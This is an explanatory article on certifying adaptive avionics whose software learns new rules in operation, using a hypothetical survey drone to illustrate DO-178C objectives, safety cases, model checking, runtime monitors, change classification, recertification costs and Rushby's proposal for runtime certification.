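# Checking learned rules at runtime in adaptive avionics, and whether recertification can be avoided after each change

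## Learned rules, certification and the safety argument

Adaptive avionics are aircraft electronics whose software changes its own behaviour after development, by learning, retuning itself or rearranging its parts. Engineers have worked on such systems for decades, chiefly in flight control, because software that can adjust to a damaged wing may keep an aircraft flying when fixed software would not. Getting these systems approved is harder. An aviation authority must certify an aircraft and its systems before they enter service, and in *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) treats certification as a judgement that using a system in a particular setting carries no unacceptable risk.

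Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, trace the difficulty to an assumption in current civil practice that engineers will completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Software that learns during operation breaks this assumption. Recertification, which means repeating all or part of the certification work and the approval after a change, is a poor fit for software that might change every week. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) reviewed the field for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* and found adaptive controllers in military and research projects but none in commercial aircraft. A 2026 US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify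 learning software with confidence.

### A drone that loses its radio link

A remote pilot flies a drone over a radio link. If the link fails, the aircraft follows pre-programmed procedures until the link returns or the flight ends safely, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*. Air traffic controllers care a lot about these procedures because nobody can command the aircraft while it is in their airspace. FAA researchers tested controllers in simulations of lost links and recommended that controllers learn of the loss within two minutes, and that the drone's route contain no turn for at least four minutes after they receive it.

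Suppose a small survey drone has one rule for losing its link, R1: hold course for four minutes, then fly back to base. (To keep the example simple, controllers receive the route at the moment the link fails.) After several flights that end with a nearly flat battery, the drone's learning component produces R2: if the link is down, the battery is below 40 per cent and the alternate landing site is nearer than base, turn at once and fly to the alternate site. R2 is a learned rule, a condition-and-action rule that the system derived itself.

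The authority had approved R1, the requirement behind it and the tests of it. It may also have approved the learning component as a piece of code. It could not have approved R2, which did not exist yet. R2 looks sensible, but "at once" takes away the four minutes that controllers need, and R2's flight history would not reveal this flaw.

### What can change, and when

R2 is a symbolic rule, which a person or a program can read. Soar, a long-established software architecture for building agents out of such rules, produces new ones by a process called chunking. When its existing rules do not determine what to do next, Soar opens a subgoal and reasons until it reaches a result. Chunking then combines the rules that fired into a single new rule, so that Soar can reach the result directly next time. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Soar needs to learn a rule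 only once before using it, so it could start using a rule because of a single odd episode. However, Soar writes its rules in first-order logic, which, as *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) points out, makes them amenable to verification.

A learning component could instead retune a number in flight, such as the autopilot's gain, which sets how hard the drone steers for each degree of heading error. This change creates no new rule to read. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that testing works poorly here because a real-valued parameter has infinitely many possible values even within a narrow range, so no set of tests can cover them all. Testers also struggle to determine the correct output, because it depends on an internal state that learning has shaped and that nobody can observe directly.

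A new configuration rearranges the parts without changing the rules or numbers. If a processor fails and the drone moves its link-loss software to another one, the text of R1 stays the same, but the rule may now run too late. Wilkinson and colleagues list missed real-time deadlines and components without enough computing resources among the hazards for software of this kind.

None of this applies to an autopilot that looks up its gain in a table by airspeed. Its behaviour varies with airspeed, but engineers analysed every table entry beforehand, so ordinary verification is enough.

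When a system learns matters as much as what kind of change it makes. In offline learning, the developer finishes and freezes the learning before the system enters service. If the drone had learned R2 in a simulator, the authority would receive fixed software and could examine R2 like any other part of it, even though no person wrote the rule. In online learning, the system keeps learning in service, including in flight, either continuously or from time to time.

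Very little guidance exists for a rule like R2, which is symbolic and learned in flight. Standards bodies have started with models trained offline. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports that the first version of ARP6983/ED-324, the planned industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples. In August 2025, the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE has set a mid-2027 target for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. EASA, the European regulator, limited its 2024 guidance to machine learning and left symbolic methods for later issues.

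### How airborne software earns approval

The safety work starts from hazards, such as the drone losing its link and flying into another aircraft's path. Two industry documents guide this stage. ARP-4761 covers safety assessment methods, and ARP-4754A covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. This stage produces requirements, such as "after a link loss the drone shall not turn for four minutes", and an assurance level for the software that implements them. The level depends on how severe a failure would be, from Level A, where it could be catastrophic, to Level E, where it has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence.

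DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software since 2011, applies from that point. Developers break high-level requirements into low-level ones, write code that traces to them, and test the code against them. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. R2 has three conditions joined by "and", so four tests would be enough, one with all three conditions true and three with only one condition false, a different one each time.

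R2 could pass all four and the developer would have learned very little. Tests under DO-178C compare code with a requirement, and R2 has no requirement above it. A developer could write one afterwards by describing what R2 does, but the tests would then show only that R2 matches its own description. Rushby notes that DO-178B, the previous edition, establishes that software is correct with respect to its requirements, while the higher-level hazard analysis has to establish whether those requirements make the aircraft safe. Someone would therefore have to trace R2 back to the hazards. For modifications that people make, ARP-4754A already calls for this through a change impact analysis, which finds the requirements, tests and claims that a change affects. How much new approval is needed depends on the legal class of the change.

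DO-178C has supplements, including one on formal methods (mathematical proof and exhaustive analysis of software), that matter for learned rules because they let developers replace some testing with analysis. Wilkinson and colleagues base their hopes for adaptive systems largely on this. They also conclude that software assurance alone cannot make an adaptive system safe, and recommend that developers write an explicit safety case.

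### Writing the argument down

A safety argument is the reasoning that links evidence to the claim that a system is safe. Much of this reasoning is implicit under a standard like DO-178C, which prescribes the evidence, and experience suggests that this evidence is enough. A safety case states the full argument and its evidence for a specific system and context, which makes it easier to see which step a change has weakened.

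Many engineers draw safety cases in the Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines its elements. A goal is a claim, and a strategy describes how a goal follows from smaller goals. A solution refers to an item of evidence, and a context states the circumstances in which a claim is meant to be true. Two kinds of arrow connect these elements, "supported by" and "in context of", and no goal may support itself, either directly or through other elements. Five nodes are enough to draw the safety case for the drone with R1 alone.

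| Node | Kind | Text | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The drone's response to a lost link is acceptably safe | Supported by St1; in context of C1 |
| C1 | Context | R1 is the only rule for a lost link | |
| St1 | Strategy | Argument over every rule that can act after a link loss | Supported by G2 |
| G2 | Goal | R1 keeps the drone clear of other traffic | Supported by Sn1 |
| Sn1 | Solution | Analysis and test results for R1 | |

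When R2 appears, Sn1 is unaffected and G2 is still true. But C1 is now false, and St1, which is supposed to argue over every rule, covers only one of the two. Repairing the argument requires rewriting C1 to include both rules and adding a sixth node, G3, under St1. G3 states that "R2 keeps the drone clear of other traffic". It has no evidence yet, so it is an undeveloped goal, which is marked in the notation with a hollow diamond.

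G1 lacks support as long as G3 is undeveloped. The practical issue for adaptive avionics is whether a program can supply the missing evidence without an engineer. A circle labelled "checker report" under G3 would complete the diagram, but SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument. The report has to address the right property and come from a trustworthy checker.

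### Three moments at which to check

A static checker examines a rule or a piece of code before it is admitted, without running it. Given the property "no turn within four minutes of a link loss", even a crude checker could find the words "at once" in R2 and reject the rule.

Model checking goes further and searches every state of a model to see whether a stated property can fail. If the model describes the drone by its link (up or down), its battery (above or below 40 per cent), the nearer site (base or alternate) and the minutes since the loss (0 to 5), it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 states. The search finds that the property fails when the link is down, the battery is low and the alternate site is nearer, because the drone turns at minute 0. If the learning component then adds "and four minutes have passed" to R2, the corrected rule satisfies the property, but the search finds a conflict that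 reading R2 alone would miss. At minute 4 both rules fire, and R1 sends the drone to base while R2 sends it to the alternate site.

The search is exhaustive only over the model, and those 48 combinations include no wind, no faulty battery gauge and no other aircraft parked on the alternate site. Someone also has to translate the agent into a model. In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues outline the intended process, in which a Soar agent learns offline and uses its new rules only after formal verification. But in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026) translated three toy models for a model checker by hand. They found the work tedious and error-prone, and they left out chunking, the mechanism that creates new rules. They also cite earlier work that translates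 Soar agents automatically, including agents that learn by reinforcement, so translation may be less of an obstacle than their experiment suggests.

Runtime verification checks a stated property of the system as it runs. A component called a monitor does the checking and can hand over to a fallback controller, which is simpler and fully verified. On the drone, a monitor that tracks the time and heading would detect R2 starting its early turn, even if nobody had checked R2. It would also detect a gust pushing the drone towards the edge of its permitted airspace, an event the 48-state model could not represent.

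A monitor can ensure only safety properties, a limit that Rushby traces through earlier work on security and safety. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, and any violation occurs at a definite moment. "The drone lands within 25 minutes of losing its link" is a safety property, although an alarm at minute 25 may come too late to help. "The drone eventually lands" is not, because however long the drone has been in the air, it might still land later.

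The fallback can also be a weak point. If the monitor rejects R2 and restores R1, the drone heads for a distant base on a low battery, which is the situation that led to R2. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that switching from a learned numerical value to a fallback value can itself upset the aircraft, and that controllers that retune themselves directly may have no usable backup.

Engineers can instead try to make the safety argument once for the whole learning method, by showing in advance that nothing it could learn would be unsafe. For learned numbers, Wilkinson and colleagues would confine each parameter to a range that guarantees stability. They would want the proof before the system enters service, and would use monitors in case an assumption fails. For the drone, the developer might restrict the learning component to rules of the form "after four minutes, if the battery is below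 some threshold, fly to one of these three surveyed sites". The component could not then express the original R2, and one argument would cover every rule it could still learn.

This is the most attractive option if it works, because the safety argument need not change when the drone learns a new rule. But it gives little assurance that any particular rule is wise. Within the permitted form, the drone could still learn to pick the farthest of the three sites when its battery is at 5 per cent, and it would not detect that a site had closed since the survey. Each further restriction removes some bad rules and some useful ones. The proof looks much harder for a more open-ended method such as chunking, since it would have to show that a composed rule never does anything the original reasoning would not have done in the same situation.

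Whichever check a developer chooses, any system that changes after approval raises two separate questions, whether the safety argument still holds and whether the system needs a new approval. A model checker might supply sound evidence for G3 within seconds, but the authority might still insist on a new approval because the software differs from what it certified. Conversely, an authority that had accepted the restricted learning component in advance might not require a new approval for a new rule, even though the alternate site had closed and the safety argument had failed unnoticed.

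## What aviation authorities require when software behaviour changes, and what it costs

Aviation law has no special category for software that rewrites itself, so the ordinary rules for design changes apply. These start from the type certificate, which approves the design of an aircraft model. Under US rules, an aircraft is airworthy only if it conforms to its type design and is in a condition for safe operation. Suppose the survey drone has a type certificate and its approved design contains R1. If it then flies with R2, it no longer matches that design, however good R2 may be. The approved design could include the learning component and whatever rules it produces only if the original approval covered every rule the component could learn, including R2.

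### Minor and major changes

Part 21 of the US aviation regulations divides changes to a type design into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The European Union's Part 21 uses nearly the same test but adds environmental characteristics such as noise. Neither definition depends on the size of the change. R2 is one line long, but it changes where the drone goes after a link failure. Controllers plan around that, so the maker would struggle to classify R2 as minor.

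The class of a change determines who must review it. In the United States, a manufacturer can approve a minor change under a method that the FAA accepts, without first submitting the supporting data. For a major change, the applicant must submit the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the regulations, and wait for the FAA or one of its delegates to agree. The approval is an amended or supplemental type certificate, but a company that does not hold the original certificate can apply only for a supplemental one. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

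In Europe, a company with a design organisation approval can classify its own changes and approve the minor ones. Since 2019, EASA has also been able to let such companies approve certain major changes. Some changes can therefore already reach an aircraft without the authority examining them individually. But EASA grants this privilege to an organisation after auditing its staff and procedures, and trusting a learning component on board a drone is very different from trusting an audited organisation.

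European guidance also normally classifies a change to Level A or Level B executable code as major if a failure of the software could have serious effects. The exception is a change that only varies a parameter within a range already verified in earlier certification work. A retuned autopilot gain could qualify if the whole range had been verified. R2 could not, because it adds new conditions and a new action.

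A developer might try to avoid this by keeping the rules in a data file that an unchanging program reads. DO-178C calls such files parameter data items and lets developers verify them separately from the code, but only if, among other conditions, they can verify all the behaviour that a file's contents could cause. This is feasible for a list of landing-site coordinates but not for a file that might hold any rule, so the original problem remains.

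### One update, from proposal to approval

Suppose the maker's engineers like the idea behind R2 and want to ship the corrected version, with its four-minute wait, to every drone as an ordinary update. This example uses invented details but follows the usual steps.

Engineers begin with a change impact analysis. According to Wilkinson and colleagues' summary of ARP-4754A, the initial analysis has to include the modification's effect on the original safety assessments, and engineers confirm or update the analysis after verification. Under DO-178C's section on modifying approved software, engineers should work out how a changed requirement affects other requirements and look for coupling between components, which may force them to re-verify more than the part they edited. They can find the affected area by analysing data flow, control flow, timing and traceability.

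The data flow analysis for the drone shows that R1 needed only the link status, a clock and the position of the base, while the corrected R2 also reads the battery gauge and the list of alternate landing sites. The gauge had only driven a display on the ground, so its software is Level D, while the link-loss software is Level B. A false low reading could now divert the drone unnecessarily to an alternate site, and a false high reading could keep it flying towards a base it cannot reach. The engineers have to bring the gauge software up to Level B or add an independent check on the battery voltage, and either job takes more work than writing the rule.

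The next step is re-verification, in which reviewers check the new requirement against the hazards, then check the code against the requirement. Testers run the four cases that exercise R2's conditions, plus a fifth to confirm that R2 takes priority when both rules fire at minute 4. They also measure whether the extra work still fits in the time available to the link-loss software.

Regression testing means rerunning old tests to check that behaviour meant to stay the same has not changed. Some of the old tests for R1 will now fail. One might set the battery to 30 per cent and expect the drone to return to base, but the updated software correctly sends it to the alternate site. An engineer has to decide, for each failure, whether the test is out of date or the software is wrong. A program can rerun a thousand tests overnight, but it cannot make this decision without information about what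 the drone is supposed to do.

The maker then updates its certification documents, including the summary of what it modified, and submits the modification for approval as a major change. When a drone learns R2 in flight, none of these steps happens. Nobody has reviewed the battery gauge, and the old test that expects a return to base is still on file as evidence, although the drone no longer behaves that way.

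### Finding the claims that a change damages

Impact analysis under DO-178C deals mainly with requirements, code and tests. The safety case needs a similar analysis, which is often difficult because the argument is spread through long documents. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes other difficulties, drawing on discussions with Rolls-Royce safety engineers. Engineers had trouble recognising that a harmless-looking change mattered and following its indirect effects. They also lacked a way to justify their response, which could range from leaving the safety case alone to revising all of it. Often nobody had written down the assumptions that a change might have broken.

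Kelly and McDermid's method relies on the explicit links in the Goal Structuring Notation. They divide the safety case into requirements, evidence, context and the argument that connects them. A change in the world enters the safety case as a challenge to a requirement, a piece of evidence or an item of context. In the damage phase, the engineer marks the corresponding node in the diagram with a cross and follows the links outwards to find which goals are threatened. These include every goal that relies on a crossed solution or is stated in a crossed context. In the recovery phase, the engineer chooses a repair and follows its consequences too, since a repair can damage another part of the argument.

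The drone's safety case shows why one pass may not be enough. Adding R2 puts a cross on C1, the context that R1 is the only rule for a lost link, and the damage spreads to G1, the claim that the response is acceptably safe. The engineers recover by adding the four-minute wait and giving R2 priority over R1. But this repair changes what happens at minute 4 when the battery is low. The original analysis of R1 covered that situation, so Sn1, the evidence for R1, now gets a cross too, although adding R2 as a separate rule had not affected it. The engineers have to repeat the process until a repair causes no new damage.

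A program could do much of this tracing, because following links in a diagram is mechanical, but recognising the challenge is much harder to automate. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British trains. The original safety argument assumes that drivers will respond to the buzzer, but if it sounds too often, they may learn to cancel it without thinking. The safety case is then wrong even though no component has changed. A learned rule is easier to notice than a change in the habits of the controllers who have to deal with the drone, because the learning component can signal only that it has produced a rule.

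### Why small changes are expensive

People in the industry often complain that the cost of recertification depends on the size of the system rather than the size of the change. Britain's Industrial Avionics Working Group, made up of defence companies, took this complaint as the starting point for its work on modular safety cases. The cost arises because, if engineers cannot show that a change does not affect the rest of the system, the safest course is to verify everything again. The more tightly the parts depend on each other, the harder this is to show.

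Modular avionics makes the problem worse but also offers a solution. In older aircraft, each function had its own hardware. In integrated modular avionics, many applications share the same computers, so a change to one might take memory or processor time from another. To prevent this, the operating system gives each application a partition with its own memory and slots of processor time, and the developer has to show that no application can use memory or processor time outside its partition.

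DO-297, the industry guidance for integrated modular avionics, uses partitioning to support incremental certification. The authority can accept a computing module first, then an application, then the integrated system, before approving the installation on an aircraft. The developer can then reuse the accepted evidence without having it reviewed again. The guidance also has a separate task for changing a module or an application. If the developer changes one application and leaves the partitions unchanged, it has to re-verify that application and its interfaces, but it can reuse most of the evidence for the other applications.

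On the drone, partitioning would stop a slow evaluation of R2 from taking processor time the autopilot needs. It would not prevent the early turn, because the link-loss application is authorised to send turn commands to the autopilot, and the partitioning software cannot distinguish a bad command from a good one.

Modular safety cases address this gap with contracts between modules. The link-loss module might guarantee that it will never command a turn in the first four minutes, and the argument about air traffic would rely on this guarantee rather than the text of R1. The corrected R2 preserves the guarantee that the original R2 broke, so nobody has to reopen the air traffic argument. This is the closest ordinary certification practice comes to what a self-changing system needs, because a checker could compare each new rule with a short list of guarantees. The method works only for dependencies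 that somebody thought to put in a contract. If the list has no guarantee about the battery gauge, the check will pass and the problem with the Level D software will remain.

Public figures for the cost of a single software change are rare, since manufacturers have little reason to publish them. Calvin Biesecker reported one estimate in *Avionics* magazine in 2017. Robert Hickey, an aviation cybersecurity manager at the US Department of Homeland Security, estimated that changing one line of code in a piece of avionics equipment costs $1 million and takes a year. He was speaking about security patches at a conference, and the figure came with no breakdown, so it is better evidence of the order of magnitude people in the field expect than of a typical price.

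A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the frequency of changes matters. In this example, each approval has a fixed cost of $50,000 for planning, documents and review by the authority, plus $1,000 to re-verify each requirement, test or claim that the change affects. A well-contained change affects 20 of these items, but in a system where nobody can show containment, the same change affects all 2,000.

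| | Contained change (20 items) | Uncontained change (2,000 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one approval | $70,000 | $2.05 million |
| One change a year | $70,000 | $2.05 million |
| One change a week | $3.64 million | $106.6 million |
| One change a week, if re-verification were free | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |

Free re-verification would cut the weekly bill by 98 per cent for the uncontained change but by only 29 per cent for the contained one, because most of the money there already goes on the fixed cost. Automatic checking therefore saves the most where the architecture is worst, and approval becomes the main expense in a well-designed modular system. To make 52 contained changes for the price of one, the maker would have to cut the whole cost of each approval to about $1,350, including the authority's time.

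The maker could also save up a year's rules and submit them together. If the rules affected different items, this would cost $1.09 million, less than a third of the price of weekly approvals. But a rule the drone learned in January would wait until December, and the alternate site might have closed by then.

Slow approval also creates a backlog. If an approval takes a year, as in Hickey's estimate, and a drone produces one rule a week, 52 rules are waiting at any time. Engineers analysed each rule against a version of the software without the other 51, some of which may interact with it. Approving the rules one by one in the order they arrived would mean repeatedly redoing parts of the analysis. A fleet multiplies the problem, because 20 drones that each learn from their own flights would soon have 20 different sets of rules.

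### The DO-178C objectives that learning breaks

Some of the evidence that DO-178C requires may be impossible to produce for a system that keeps learning. A NASA-funded study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues surveyed intelligent and adaptive algorithms and identified certification gaps for each approach. Wilkinson and colleagues examined a single design in more detail, a flight controller that updates its own numerical parameters on board. They went through the DO-178C objectives to see which would become harder to meet.

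Under DO-178C, engineers trace requirements down to code to show that they have implemented everything, and trace code back up to requirements to find unintended functions, which they must remove or justify. Wilkinson and colleagues found traceability difficult in both directions for their controller, because its behaviour depends on its operating history as well as its code. By this logic, R2 would count as a defect because it has no requirement above it, even though the component is meant to learn new rules.

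DO-178C requires a predictable architecture, but this is less of an obstacle for adaptive systems than it sounds. Wilkinson and colleagues note that their controller is deterministic once its starting conditions, including everything it has learned, are fully defined, although people often describe adaptive systems as non-deterministic. Two copies with the same learned values and the same inputs would behave identically. The practical difficulty is that engineers on the ground do not know the learned values in advance. A symbolic rule has an advantage here over a large set of numbers, because a technician could download the drone's rules after a flight and read them.

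Testers face endless parameter values, unknown correct outputs, and a controller whose right answer may change while it is still settling on new values. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the range of learned states also makes it harder to establish the most time and memory the software could need. A rule-based drone has a simple version of this problem, since it must evaluate each added rule on every cycle.

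Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised, and developers use it to find gaps in their tests and code that should not be there. For learning software, tests can reach full coverage without checking all the learned behaviour. Suppose the drone stores its rules as data, and a small program reads them and acts on them. Tests with R1 alone might exercise every line and every decision in that program. Coverage would then be 100 per cent before R2 existed and would stay there after R2 was added. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that developers need a new measure of how much of the learned state space they have verified, and a way to divide this space into a manageable number of equivalent regions. They knew of no technique for either. They suggested using formal proof to cover all paths through the program, but said this would still not meet Level A's coverage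 requirement for individual conditions.

Some other objectives are no harder to meet for an adaptive system, such as producing the executable code and loading it onto the target computer. Partitioning and the handling of test discrepancies may be no harder either. Wilkinson and colleagues were fairly optimistic that developers could certify an adaptive controller without major changes to the regulatory framework if they shifted work from testing to analysis and wrote the required safety properties in mathematical form at the system level.

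This may not extend to R2. Wilkinson and colleagues ran out of resources before finishing their table of objectives, and they recommended trying the approach on a real system. They chose a controller that learns numbers within a fixed structure, and left out genetic algorithms and self-modifying software because these looked extremely difficult to model. A component that writes itself new rules is arguably closer to the software they left out.

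Freezing the system before approval helps, but it does not restore all the missing evidence. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, considered only models that finish learning before they are installed. Their example is software that recognises runways. No engineer can describe every way a runway might look in all weathers and lighting, so the developer uses a very large set of images in place of a complete requirement. Nobody can then trace an individual learned number to a requirement, and training may have introduced behaviour that the usual checks would miss. Vidot and colleagues expected offline learning to require new industry standards but no change to the regulations. A frozen R2 would be easier to deal with than the runway software, because an engineer can read it.

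### Where the authorities stand in late 2026

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once it is in use, from learning AI, which continues to change in operation, and treats the two as separate assurance problems. By these definitions, R2 is learned AI if the maker installs it as a fixed rule, and the component that produced it in flight is learning AI. The agency also favours gaining experience with lower-risk uses before moving to more critical ones.

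Work done for and with the FAA has concentrated on systems that finish learning before they enter service. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) reports on an industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The project concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not learn after entering service. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), NASA's advice to the FAA on what evidence to require, focuses on neural networks that stay the same once deployed. It allows developers to improve a system by collecting data in service, training a new model offline and replacing the old one. Each improvement is then an ordinary design change, with the usual approval costs.

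EASA has gone further in public, although most of its work is still in draft. Its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance without legal force, covers models that are frozen by the time of approval and excludes learning in service. EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The announcement lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation" as the additions (EASA, 2026). R2 is a form of symbolic AI, so guidance for readable rules is on the way. But that category concerns how a system represents its knowledge and leaves open whether the system may add to it in flight. The announcement does not mention learning in service.

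EASA's advanced automation category, Level 3, is also relevant to the drone. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) defines Level 3 as automated operation with limited or no real-time human intervention. A drone that picks its own landing site while its radio link is down seems to meet this definition, because the remote pilot cannot intervene. The paper lists configuration control among the evidence for AI assurance, and includes change management in the evidence that authorities need. EASA also expects authorities to ask how an operator will detect declining performance or unexpected behaviour after deployment, and all of these measures depend on someone knowing which version of the system is flying.

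Binding European rules are further off. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). According to the agency's notice, republished by Avionics and Testing Innovations, the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning and knowledge-based systems. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

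SAE International and EUROCAE missed their June 2026 target for publishing their joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Its committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish why developers could not reliably use the existing standards for AI. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* invited comments on a draft. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The supporting information and the guidance on use cases should follow in June 2027. The first version leaves out learning in flight, so a developer who wanted approval for it would still have to negotiate the requirements with the authority case by case.

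### What cheaper proofs would save

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. The best-known example, a small operating system kernel called seL4, took about 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). If results like this carry over to avionics, the $1,000 for each affected item in the calculation above could fall to almost nothing.

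The seL4 project also shows that a machine able to redo proofs would save the most work on changes that affect many parts of a system. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that a new system call combining existing ones took a day to code and less than a week of proof repair. Another feature added less than 5 per cent to the kernel's code but interacted with many other parts, and re-verification took about a person-year. Avionics engineers have the same complaint about recertification, that a small change can require a lot of rework, and seL4 had this problem even though it relied on proof.

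The authority would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, either. A separate, much simpler program checks each step, and an error by the AI would normally make the check fail. EASA's conference paper similarly says that any AI tool may not need qualification, the process of showing that a tool is fit for certification work, if someone independently verifies all of its output. The proof checker would still need qualification.

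However, a proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. Many of the properties in the Anthropic project are ones any programmer would want, such as the absence of memory errors. The rule "No turn within four minutes of a link loss" comes instead from simulations with air traffic controllers. Somebody had to run the simulations, decide that four minutes was enough and write that down as a requirement. Without that requirement, an AI could have proved many facts about R2, but none about air traffic. Similarly, a proof that R2 behaves correctly for every battery gauge reading would not establish that the readings are accurate.

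The program that engineers analyse also differs from the executable code that runs on the aircraft. In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues found that the available formal tools could not fully show that executable code on the target computer met its requirements or its worst-case timing limits. Better provers may help, but timing also depends on the processor, so someone has to supply an accurate model of it.

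Human review makes up much of the rest of the cost. People classify the change, decide whether the safety assessment still covers the hazards, and judge whether a failed regression test reveals a fault or an outdated expectation. AI could help prepare this work, which might reduce the fixed cost considerably. But the authority's decision is a legal act by an accountable body, and a faster proof does not remove the need for it. The authority could make fewer decisions by agreeing in advance which changes need no new approval, as regulators already do for some medical devices. It could also accept checks made during operation in place of some of the evidence it now requires beforehand.

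## Rushby's proposal to move part of certification to runtime

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, made the first full proposal to do part of certification in operation, in papers from 2007 to 2009. The idea began with configuration files rather than learning. In integrated modular avionics, a file sets how many partitions the operating system creates and what memory, time and software each one gets. Such a file can run to 50,000 lines, and a mistake in it could disable many functions at once. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) pointed out that testing is very difficult because a product may have many possible configurations, while each aircraft might configure itself only once. A program could instead check the one configuration about to be loaded against the requirements.

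In *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) extended this to systems that rearrange themselves or generate new behaviour in flight. Such adaptive systems postpone part of their design until runtime, so he suggested postponing part of the safety case too. Only automated calculations can move to runtime, though. On the ground, people still have to make the judgements that need a human and show that the models behind the calculations match the real components.

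A check can be easier in flight than at design time, because a program in flight can start from the system's present state and look only as far ahead as necessary, while engineers at design time have to allow for every state the system might ever reach.

### Why Rushby prefers arguments to standards

Under DO-178B, Level A software needs a demanding kind of test coverage. Rushby notes that the standard doesn't make clear whether this evidence is meant to show that the testing was thorough, that the requirements were good, or that the code has no unintended functions. If a learned rule later invalidates the coverage evidence, engineers cannot tell which of these claims is no longer supported.

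It is also unclear how much the extra evidence achieves. Rushby cites a study that applied static analysis to Level A and Level B avionics software and found significant numbers of anomalies, with no discernible difference between the levels. He says suppliers may use the same development process for both, so the study does not prove that the extra tests are useless. Testing alone could never be enough for Level A, because a typical target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, and engineers cannot accurately measure software failure rates much below one in a thousand.

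In *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby accepts that standards work well in fields that change slowly, where long experience supports the prescribed methods. Adaptive software has no such record, its requirements are deliberately incomplete, and Rushby sees no clear way for it to comply with DO-178B. In a safety case, developers could set aside whether the learning component is "correct" and argue instead about the hazards it introduces.

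The obvious objection is that a long argument can look plausible and still contain a mistake. Rushby's answer is to write parts of the argument as theorems:

A1, ..., An, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", so if assumptions A1 to An hold, system S meets requirement R. Some advocates of safety cases express doubt in the conclusion, with words like "presumably". Rushby would put the doubt into the assumptions, so that a program can check the reasoning and people can concentrate on whether the assumptions are believable.

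The attempt to prove a theorem can also reveal assumptions that nobody had noticed. Rushby modelled a pair of identical controllers with a checker that compares their outputs and reports a fault if they differ. The claim was that the output is correct unless the checker has reported a fault. A model checker kept finding counterexamples until Rushby had added three assumptions:

- Two faulty controllers never produce the same output.
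- Controllers that receive different inputs never produce the same output.
- When both controllers receive the same input, it is the correct one.

The proof succeeded with all three assumptions and failed if any one was removed. The runs for which Rushby reports times took less than a tenth of a second. Engineers then need to support each assumption separately. To check whether faulty controllers might agree, they would look for common causes, such as a shared power supply, and estimate the probability of a coincidence. They could deal with different inputs by comparing the inputs in operation, and with wrong inputs by studying the device that distributes the sensor data.

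These controllers do not learn anything, and Rushby left an explicitly adaptive example for later work. The survey drone can fill the gap.

### How a learned rule changes the proof

Suppose the requirement R is that, after losing its link, the drone makes no turn for four minutes and then lands on a clear site before its battery runs out. S is the drone with R1 as its only link-loss rule. Its permitted area is small enough that it is still within 15 minutes of base when the four-minute wait ends, so it never needs to fly for more than 19 minutes after losing its link. The proof uses three assumptions.

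| Assumption | Possible support | After the drone learns R2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1: the clock that times the wait is accurate | Bench tests against a reference clock | Still sufficient |
| A2: the battery has at least 20 minutes left when the link fails | A check in flight, which sends the drone home before the figure falls too low | Still sufficient |
| A3: the base is clear for landing | Analysis of how staff run the base | True, but the drone may now land elsewhere |

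When the drone adopts the corrected R2, with its four-minute wait and priority over R1, S becomes a different system, S′. The evidence for all three assumptions is still valid because none of it depends on the drone's rules, but the proof has to be redone because S was one of its premises.

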